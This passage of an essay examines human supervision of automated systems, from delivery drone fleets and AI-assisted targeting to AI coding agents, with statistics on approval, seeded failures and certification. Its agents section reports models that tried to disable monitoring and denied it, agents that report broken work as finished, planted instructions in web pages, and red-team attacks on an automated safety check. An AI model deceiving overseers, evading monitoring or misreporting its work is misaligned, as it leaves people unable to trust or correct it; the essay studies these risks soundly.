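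Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary on the case, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying she was reading work messages on one phone while a television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

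The outcome fits Elish's idea well, since only the person nearest the crash was convicted of a crime. But the case is not a clear example of it, because Vasquez had only one car to watch, probably had time to save Herzberg, and was distracted at least partly by her own choice. Uber also took some of the blame, since the NTSB criticised it publicly and at length.

The supervisor of 40 drones was looking away because another drone needed help. If a court asked the NTSB's question of what an attentive person would have had time to do, the answer would favour the supervisor and draw attention to the company's choices, such as the number of drones per supervisor and the lack of an automatic response. Vasquez's conviction is therefore weak evidence that courts would convict a supervisor who had no chance to intervene.

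### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody may deserve the blame for such an accident. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn from experience. His argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. If a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control it. The machine can't be morally responsible either, so there may be no one responsible for an injury it causes.

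The drone accident can look like this: the supervisor had no time to act, the engineers didn't know that the drone would sink over that garden, and the manager who chose the ratio had never heard of the woman who lived there. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described the related "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it becomes hard to tell who was responsible for what.

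Critics reply that several people can share responsibility for an accident. An engineer can be responsible for a poor alert, a manager for an excessive workload and an executive for ignoring warnings, even though none of them could have caused the injury alone. Each still bears a share of the responsibility, although the shares are harder to work out when many people contributed.

Critics also point to the people who designed the job, who could have foreseen accidents like this one, if not this one in particular. If a company keeps 40 drones in the air for 105 hours a week, they fly about 218,000 hours a year. Suppose an urgent alert sounds once per 10,000 flight hours and the supervisor is busy 40 per cent of the time. The company can then expect about 22 urgent alerts a year, about nine of them while the supervisor is dealing with something else. Whoever approves the ratio of drones to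 supervisors knowing these figures has accepted that risk on other people's behalf, and would be a natural candidate for the tracing condition.

This reply is convincing for a known weakness, such as a busy supervisor, but weaker for a fault that careful testing would not have revealed. There may be nobody to blame for such a fault, but the same is true of many ordinary accidents, such as a tree that looked healthy falling on a car. The woman still needs compensation, and strict liability can provide it without finding anyone at fault.

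If strict liability makes the company pay automatically and nobody asks why the supervisor missed the alert, the company may keep assigning each supervisor the same number of aircraft. An investigation can show why the alert was missed, but United States law bars parties from using an NTSB accident report in a civil claim for damages, so the woman's lawyers would have to reconstruct the supervisor's workload with their own experts.

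### Disputes and insurance in 2026

Public disputes about delivery drones have mostly been about issues other than who should compensate an injured person. For example, Ryan (2026), in *States Sue FAA Over Drone Delivery Review*, reports that fifteen states and a Texas county sued the FAA in September over its review of the environmental and safety effects of expanded drone operations.

A closer example is a claim involving a ground delivery robot. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a Tempe woman's lawsuit against Starship Technologies. She alleges that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working in a university car park. The number of robots per supervisor could matter if a person was supposed to be watching the robot remotely and could have stopped it in time.

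In November 2026 an Amazon drone crashed into the roof of a Michigan home after making a delivery, according to Jackson (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone slams into Michigan roof*. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, as Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports. The NTSB could establish how many drones the supervisor was watching and what the screen showed, which remained unclear after Amazon's earlier accidents.

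Insurers could base premiums on the number of drones per supervisor before courts rule on that ratio. European rules already require commercial drone operators to insure against injuring people on the ground, but the minimum cover depends on the aircraft's weight. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, it is 750,000 special drawing rights (about a million dollars), whether a company has one supervisor for each drone or one for every 40.

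The number of drones per supervisor can still affect whether an insurer pays. Aviation policies commonly require the company to fly within its approvals. If a regulator had approved 20 drones per supervisor and the company was flying 40, the insurer might refuse the claim, even if a supervisor with 20 drones would also have responded too late. An insurer could also charge more for higher ratios, or ask for test results showing how quickly supervisors respond when they are already busy.

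## Human control in weapons, AI regulation and AI agents

Years before delivery drones raised the issue, campaigners against autonomous weapons were asking what a human operator must be able to do. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Governments began discussing the subject in Geneva the following year, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

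The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. American officials treat "appropriate" as flexible. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot.

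The directive is stricter about autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. Operators must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive doesn't specify how much time they must have. When a ship's gun is defending against missiles, they may have only seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic beforehand.

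On November 21, 2026, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 128 member countries decide by consensus, so objections from the United States and Russia were enough to prevent formal treaty negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons. A campaign coalition counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

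The International Committee of the Red Cross still calls for "meaningful human control" and uses the phrase in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement from three days before the decision. But an agreement could leave out much of the problem because of how autonomous weapons are defined. Jurist reports that UN guidance defines them as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that recommends a target for a person to approve doesn't fit that definition, even if the person has no real chance to check the recommendation.

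### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The US military used software of this kind, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The system combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

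A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. For the rest of the month the average was one every three and a half minutes. These figures measure the pace of the strikes, not the time someone spent checking each target, so they are weak evidence about the quality of review without the number of reviewers and the dates of their reviews. A single person reviewing all thousand targets as the strikes took place would have had 86 seconds for each. With 50 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could have had 72 minutes of one person's attention, or three separate reviews of 24 minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many targets weeks earlier.

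Targeting also differs from drone supervision because the decision can often wait. A drone with a failing battery keeps losing power while it waits for its supervisor, but a building usually stays where it is, so an unanswered request to strike it can simply mean no strike. Outside missile defence and other urgent cases, reviewers are therefore often short of time because of the pace commanders have chosen. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

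### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter that relays a Bloomberg investigation.

Accounts of the error emphasise different causes. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces it to a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly also blamed staff cuts in civilian harm prevention and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor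 that such systems have largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true. A human could also have made the final decision without being able to discover the mistake.

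If the record still described the site as military and the satellite images were old, a reviewer could have studied the target for an hour and found nothing wrong. A supervisor is in the same position when the drone's symbol stays on its planned route while the aircraft drifts towards a crane. A recent image might have helped the reviewer. If one was available but nobody had time to open it, the problem was the pace of the work.

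The evidence that could settle this is still secret. Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, wrote in July that the military had finished its investigation but not released it, and the Pentagon still hadn't published the findings by November 26. The public knows of them only through officials who spoke to reporters. Until the review is published, outsiders can't tell how many people checked the target, how long they took, what they saw on their screens or whether anyone objected.

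### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, turns human oversight into a list of abilities. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or help the police assess evidence. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

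- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

This covers noticing a problem, understanding it and having a command that helps. The list does not mention time, although someone who always acts too late can hardly be overseeing the system "effectively". The Act also does not limit how many systems one person may watch. Its closest equivalent to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

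The clause on automation bias is weaker than it seems. It calls for awareness of the bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that an overseer can be fully aware of it and still be affected. The stop button requirement also assumes that stopping is safe, but a drone at 200 feet has to land somewhere first, whereas a recruitment program can halt at any moment.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

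Most of this will not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves aviation products largely to the EU's aviation law. It does require the European Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes rules for AI safety components under that law. In November 2025 the EU aviation agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, with more autonomous systems left for later. A fleet of 50 drones in which a person handles only exceptions is hard to classify under this scheme, because a company could describe it as teamwork even if critics would call it autonomous.

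### Oversight that legitimises a flawed system

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human input.

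He first makes the empirical claim that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and seldom recognise an algorithm's mistakes. He then argues that the policies give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. If everyone believes that a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision, who ends up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

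Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and would let the public review that case. Under the same rule, a drone company would have to show that its supervisors can oversee the aircraft effectively, not just that it employs them.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch the errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened reports of child abuse in an American county with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores, which the staff were less likely to follow than correct ones. These workers had other information about each family, much as air traffic controllers have their own picture of the traffic. The result therefore limits Green's empirical claim without refuting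 it, and it gives little reason to expect the same from a supervisor whose only information comes from the software under supervision.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that Green's objection applies only to bad oversight. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, and a company whose overseers never catch anything would arguably be breaking it. This defense depends on regulators asking for measurements of effectiveness, and Green's criticism stands if they accept a job title and a stop button instead. Dropping the requirement before anything replaces it could also leave people harmed by automated decisions with nobody who has the authority to reverse them.

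### Approving what software agents do

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Programmers often supervise several at once. Many agents stop to ask permission before acting, so there are records of how people respond to thousands of requests.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

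Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. About 17 per cent rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI system judges each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

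The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic wanted to make the feature it was testing the default. Even so, the gap is very large. At Gusto, a company that uses the automated check, about 90 per cent of recent sessions contained no blocked actions, so the check isn't catching dangerous commands simply by blocking everything.

The results also give rare evidence on whether human and machine fail independently, and here they did not. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an expected 100 commands getting past both, but 110 did. The commands that the software missed were also harder for people to catch, so adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have prevented very little.

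Careful people approve actions without much scrutiny too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of the others). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

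Reviewers also seem to scrutinise finished code less as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 28 per cent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Over roughly the same months, approval of code written by humans fell. This looks like complacency, but the agents may also have improved, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality.

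### Watching and interrupting

Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

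The interpretation is plausible, though many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and another 17 per cent came from users who found it slow or excessive. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A rising interruption rate shows that people are paying attention to whether they will get what they asked for, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

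People also seem to judge plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably reflected preference, but a person can evaluate a plan, whereas a single command may mean little without context. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, a 2026 essay on these figures, concludes that people should set the rules and leave routine checks to software. It cites Green in support, although Green would also want proof that the software is fit for the job.

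### Where agents differ from aircraft

| | Delivery drones | Targeting software | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the harm? | Rarely | No | Usually, but not after a leak |
| How long is there to act? | Seconds to minutes | Often as long as commanders allow | As long as needed before a command runs, almost none afterwards |
| What if nobody responds? | The drone flies on | Usually no strike | The agent waits or continues, depending on its settings |
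| What raises the alarm? | Sensors and flight software | Analysts and intelligence checks | The agent itself or another AI system |
| How might the supervisor be misled? | Faulty sensor | Old or false intelligence | Wrong reports, planted instructions or deception |

Most of what agents do is reversible. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate came from its own model, Claude, which had access to only part of each system. At that rate, ten agents that each took 100 actions an hour would take about eight irreversible ones, or one every seven and a half minutes. A person could review those properly if software reliably picked them out. Unlike a drone in the air, the agents could wait for the answer, and the only drawback would be the delay.

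An AI agent that acts without waiting for approval leaves a supervisor even less time to intervene than a falling drone does. A command that publishes a confidential file may finish in under a second, so oversight has to happen before the command runs or come from an automatic block. Some damage can be repaired if someone notices it later, but only 20 per cent of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

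Alarms for agents are also less developed. A drone can compare its battery voltage with a known limit, but no instrument measures whether a command matches what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the agent recognises its own uncertainty. A separate AI check doesn't depend on that, but it also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's check, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the check still missed 7 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic cautions against treating this as the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were deliberately difficult.

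The comparison with aircraft is weakest when the system misleads the supervisor. A drone with a navigation fault reports a false position unintentionally, and ground radar can expose the error. An AI agent often writes the report its supervisor reads about its work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said that agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken. Outsiders can also hide instructions for the agent in a web page or document, much as someone might fool a drone with a false satellite signal.

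Those errors and attacks don't require the agent to deceive anyone deliberately, but models have done so in tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave AI models a goal and then let them discover that it conflicted with what their developers wanted. Some of the models tried to disable a monitoring system, and one usually denied it when questioned. The researchers designed the situation to see whether this could happen, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. But an agent that could recognise a test might behave well whenever someone was checking. A million supervised actions would therefore be weaker evidence about such an agent than a million recorded flights are about drones, whose batteries fail at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching.

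## Testing supervision and replacing it where it fails

A company can test whether its supervisors would catch hidden faults by creating failures and counting how many they catch in time. This is more reliable than asking the supervisors or recording how busy they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but missed defects because they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed them, and sometimes because they misread the evidence they had. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often in some tasks than in others.

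### Seeded failures

A seeded failure is a realistic simulated fault that a company inserts into a normal shift without warning. For example, the software could add an imaginary drone to the ten real ones on a supervisor's screen and, an hour later, let it drift off its route. The software would record when the first sign appeared, when the supervisor selected the drone, and whether the supervisor sent a useful command before the deadline. Commands to the imaginary drone would reach only the test software, and a message on the screen would reveal the test once it was over.

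Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle back to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reviews a study that tried it in live operations, mixing simulated data into live air traffic data for 16 radar operators. The study found no vigilance decrement. The review found only three other real-world studies of the decrement, so seeded failures could also help settle how far the laboratory results apply to real work.

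To test whether supervisors notice a drone drifting off course, the software should give a simulated drone a false satellite signal and let the normal system work out what the map shows. If the software simply draws the drift on the map, every supervisor might pass, even though a real navigation error could leave the drone's symbol on its planned route.

The company also has to count needless interventions, because a supervisor who landed every drone that looked slightly odd would catch every seeded fault. A test takes attention from real aircraft, so the software should cancel it as soon as a real aircraft raises an alert.

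### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airport security has the most experience with this method. Threat image projection adds fictional guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes using the system daily to test officers and keep them attentive. Screeners also see threats more often, which should counter the prevalence effect.

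In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, and those who were better at finding fictional threats were also better at finding real ones. They estimated that if an average screener found 79 per cent of real items, one who scored a standard deviation higher on fictional threats would find about 85 per cent.

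This is good evidence that seeded threats measure something real, and weaker evidence that they make screeners better. Detection of fictional threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. The study also had no comparison group working without fictional threats.

Screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90 per cent wouldn't necessarily find 90 per cent of real threats. One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated about a third of a sample as unrealistic. Drone supervisors could similarly learn to recognise an imaginary drone by its unusually smooth flight. *Using Threat Image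 Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large and representative library of threats, and a drone company would need a similar library of faults.

Individual scores also take a long time to become reliable. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 fictional threats before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 80 per cent when a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80 per cent took between 159 and 324 threats. A drone supervisor who got one seeded fault per shift would need about five months to reach even 100. A company could therefore use these tests to judge its whole operation long before it could fairly judge one employee.

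Buser and colleagues don't think fictional threats can replace covert tests, partly because baggage screeners who see threats only through the system may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no fictional image is present. Drone supervisors might make the opposite mistake and treat a real failure as another test. An equivalent covert test would involve flying a real drone with a deliberately faulty sensor over empty land while it appears on a supervisor's normal screen. That would test the sensors, the display, the supervisor and the command together.

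### Thirty faults or three hundred

If supervisors miss a share *m* of faults, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded faults is

(1 − m)ⁿ ≈ e^(−mn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *mn* is about 3, so the 95 per cent limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, as it was for flights without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the earlier example, a supervisor of 50 drones would encounter a real silent fault every 400 hours. The table compares waiting for these faults with seeding one fault per eight-hour shift.

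| Faults, all caught in time | The true miss rate could still be | Hours of watching, seeded faults | Hours of watching, real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 240 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 800 | 40,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,400 | 120,000 |

Supervisors who miss 5 per cent of faults would still catch 30 in a row 21 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on a 30-fault test is weak evidence that they are reliable. A perfect score on 300 faults would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 per cent. But supervisors who miss only 0.5 per cent would achieve that score just 22 per cent of the time, so most companies that good would fail. If the regulator allowed one miss, it would need about 470 faults to show the same thing with the same confidence.

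The calculation assumes that each fault is a separate test of a typical supervisor. If one supervisor in ten is much worse than the rest, and only three take part, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three is a poor one.

Seeding one fault per shift also changes the job being measured, because it makes silent faults about 50 times as common and people detect frequent signals better. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the tests continue. A company that passed and then stopped testing would have little evidence about its supervisors a year later.

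### Other ratios, faults and hours

Passing a test with 10 drones is little evidence that a supervisor can handle 50, because performance can hold steady up to some number of aircraft and then drop. In Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone's *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (1977), people watched a simulated radar display with 4, 8 or 16 targets. Those with 4 or 8 showed no decline over the session. Those with 16 were slower from the start of the comparison and slowed further over time, mainly because more of their responses took a very long time.

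The type of fault matters at least as much. Buser and colleagues' model of the covert tests implies that, at one of the airport's checkpoints, an average screener would find about 82 per cent of guns in the easiest tests, 69 per cent of knives in equally easy tests and 35 per cent of guns in the hardest. At the checkpoint for transfer passengers, the figure for easy guns is about 94 per cent. A company could similarly get a good overall score by seeding mostly easy faults. If 290 of its 300 seeded faults were failing batteries and 10 were navigation errors, a supervisor who caught them all could still miss 26 per cent of navigation errors in the long run.

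Daytime results may not apply at night either. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* found that people searched displays less accurately and responded more slowly on night shifts than on day shifts. Accuracy on the harder task fell most on the first night. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, controllers felt sleepier at night and as their shifts went on. Most delivery drones fly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., but a supervisor in California handling 7 a.m. flights in Virginia would be working at 4 a.m.

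Testing every combination of five fault types, two ratios, and day and night shifts would take 600 faults at 30 for each of the 20 combinations, or 6,000 at 300 each. A company with ten supervisors on duty at a time for 105 hours a week could seed 6,000 faults in about 11 months at one per supervisor per shift, but a company with one supervisor on duty at a time would need almost nine years. Smaller companies could pool their results if they used the same software and screens.

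### No safety credit for the supervisor

A company could avoid most of this testing by giving the supervisor no safety credit. Its safety case would then have to meet the target even if the operations centre were empty. The roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot Missy Cummings, who led the experiment in which people supervised four vehicles for four hours, has made a similar argument about weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she calls meaningful human control an ill-defined and possibly illusory goal, and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

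Her main reason is that people make poor decisions under time pressure. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Humans were in control throughout. She thinks someone asked to watch a weapon in its last seconds of flight, and perhaps call it off, is in much the same position.

Cummings describes two levels of certification. Commanders decide in advance whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions a weapon may attack it. Manufacturers and the military then have to show, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would. In 2019 she thought Tomahawk missiles met this standard for mapped, stationary targets, but weapons using machine learning to recognise moving targets did not. She also wanted to end American manufacturers'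 legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

Certifying the weapon doesn't help if people choose the wrong target. Cummings gives the example of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which an American aircraft bombed in 1999. The bomb hit the location people had chosen, but they had relied on faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error. If reports of an outdated intelligence record are right, the Tomahawk strike on the school in Minab went wrong in the same way.

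For a delivery drone, certified onboard equipment would replace the supervisor's part in each flight. A second, simpler computer could check the drone's position, height and battery against fixed limits and take over from the main software if the drone exceeded one. It would need its own sensors, because a false reading from shared sensors could mislead both computers, just as it can mislead both the software and a supervisor.

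The drone would also have to land safely by itself. Cummings notes that the US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, lands at an emergency airfield if it loses its link. A delivery drone would need landing places much closer together. If it flies at 20 metres per second and has one minute of power left, it can reach only places within 1.2 kilometres, and it has to make sure that nobody is standing where it lands.

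Machines are far easier to test than people. A company could run 3,000 simulated faults on the drone's computers in a few days. If the computers handled every fault, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they fail on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such faults. A supervisor who got one fault per eight-hour shift would need 3,000 shifts, or 24,000 hours, to show the same reliability.

Other aircraft are harder to include in the tests. Ryan reports that, under the proposed Part 108, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. If nobody is watching the drone and its sensors miss the other aircraft, avoiding a collision depends on that aircraft's pilot spotting a small drone in time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance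 between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### Failures nobody foresaw

The 3,000 simulated faults would include only those that engineers had thought of. Cummings concedes that this is a serious problem for systems based on machine learning, because engineers can't predict with much confidence how such systems will behave in unforeseen conditions. Supporters of human supervision say that the supervisor is there to handle those conditions.

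A supervisor who acts too late doesn't protect against unforeseen failures. Suppose a fleet has ten such failures in a million flights. Six leave the supervisor less than 20 seconds to act, and four leave several minutes. If the supervisor saves none of the first six aircraft and two of the other four, eight still crash. Saving two is worthwhile and may be reason enough to keep a supervisor on duty, but it can't justify flying aircraft that would be too dangerous without one.

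Tests with seeded failures can't show how many of the ten a supervisor would save, because someone has to think of a fault before inserting it. A regulator could get a better estimate by having outsiders design the faults and by replaying accidents from other companies. Supervisors would then at least face failures that the company's own engineers had not foreseen.

Another approach is to limit the damage a failure can do, whatever causes it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2016) argued that human control of weapons requires limits on autonomy that keep failures from becoming catastrophes, but doesn't require real-time supervision. For drones, this could mean lighter aircraft, routes away from crowds and a virtual fence the aircraft can't cross.

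However, limits can fail at the same time as other parts of the system. On December 21, 2024, a company flew a light show with 500 small drones over a lake in Orlando, Florida, under one remote pilot in command. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's position was off by seven degrees. An error of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. Drones collided and fell, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The misalignment had also moved the virtual fence too close to the audience, and the company had set the fence to 5 metres instead of its usual 1.

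### Stopping a whole fleet

The Orlando pilot could have paused the show after the collisions, but he judged it safer for the audience to let it continue, given the steps involved in pausing and the paths the drones were following. About 48 drones had been affected, and the rest finished the show and landed without further trouble. He may well have been right, but his decision shows that a command to stop every aircraft in the air is useful only if the company has worked out beforehand where each one will go.

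Pausing launches is much simpler because it doesn't affect aircraft already in the air. An unnecessary pause only delays a few deliveries, so any supervisor should be able to order one without asking permission. Because of the Wing trials, this command has the best evidence at high ratios. However, several supervisors in those trials responded late to the rising wind, so the design still needs an alarm for conditions that require a pause.

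The best time to stop the Orlando fleet was before take-off. About five drones had not accepted the launch data, and the crew restarted the entire fleet shortly before the show. The company later proposed allowing more time to prepare and having the chief pilot or a second-in-command check every step before launch. A delivery company could require a similar second check before it sends new software to all its drones at once.

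### Specialists for single aircraft

Some companies may prefer to have coordinators watch large fleets and hand any aircraft in trouble to a specialist. There is little direct evidence for this approach, since the handovers at NASA's Langley centre are still planned. The Nogales crash gives it some support, because the instructor recognised the problem at once, though too late to save the aircraft.

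A specialist can help only when there is time to take over and understand the situation. If the handover takes 30 seconds and understanding the situation takes another 30, a specialist can help with a low battery that leaves four minutes to act, but not with a drone that will hit a crane in 40 seconds.

Specialists also affect the ratio of aircraft to staff. Suppose ten coordinators watch 50 drones each, and each drone needs a specialist for three minutes once every ten flight hours. The 500 drones would produce 50 requests an hour, enough to keep two and a half specialists busy. With six specialists, the formula for supervisors who share requests gives about a 3 per cent chance that a request arrives when all of them are busy. The company would need 16 people for 500 drones, or one for every 31, although each coordinator watched 50. A storm that produced 20 requests at once would still overwhelm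 the specialists.

### Fewer aircraft in bad weather

A company can prepare for storms by assigning fewer aircraft to each coordinator before they arrive. The proposed Part 108 limit on aircraft per coordinator would be compatible with 50 aircraft each in calm weather and 14 when a gust front is 5 kilometres away, as in the earlier example.

The reduction has to begin well before the front is that close. With 50 drones on 20-minute flights, two or three land each minute, so the number in the air takes over 14 minutes to fall to 14 after launches stop. A front moving at 15 metres per second covers about 13 kilometres in that time. The company would have to stop launching when the front was about 18 kilometres away, relying on forecasts or distant weather stations instead of the drones' own sensors.

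Instead of reducing the fleet, the company could bring in three more supervisors to share the 50 drones. They would be hard to find locally, because every hub in the region would need extra people at the same time. A company like Wing, whose staff can supervise flights in different states, could borrow supervisors from a region with clear weather, provided they took over before the front arrived and had time to learn what each drone was doing.

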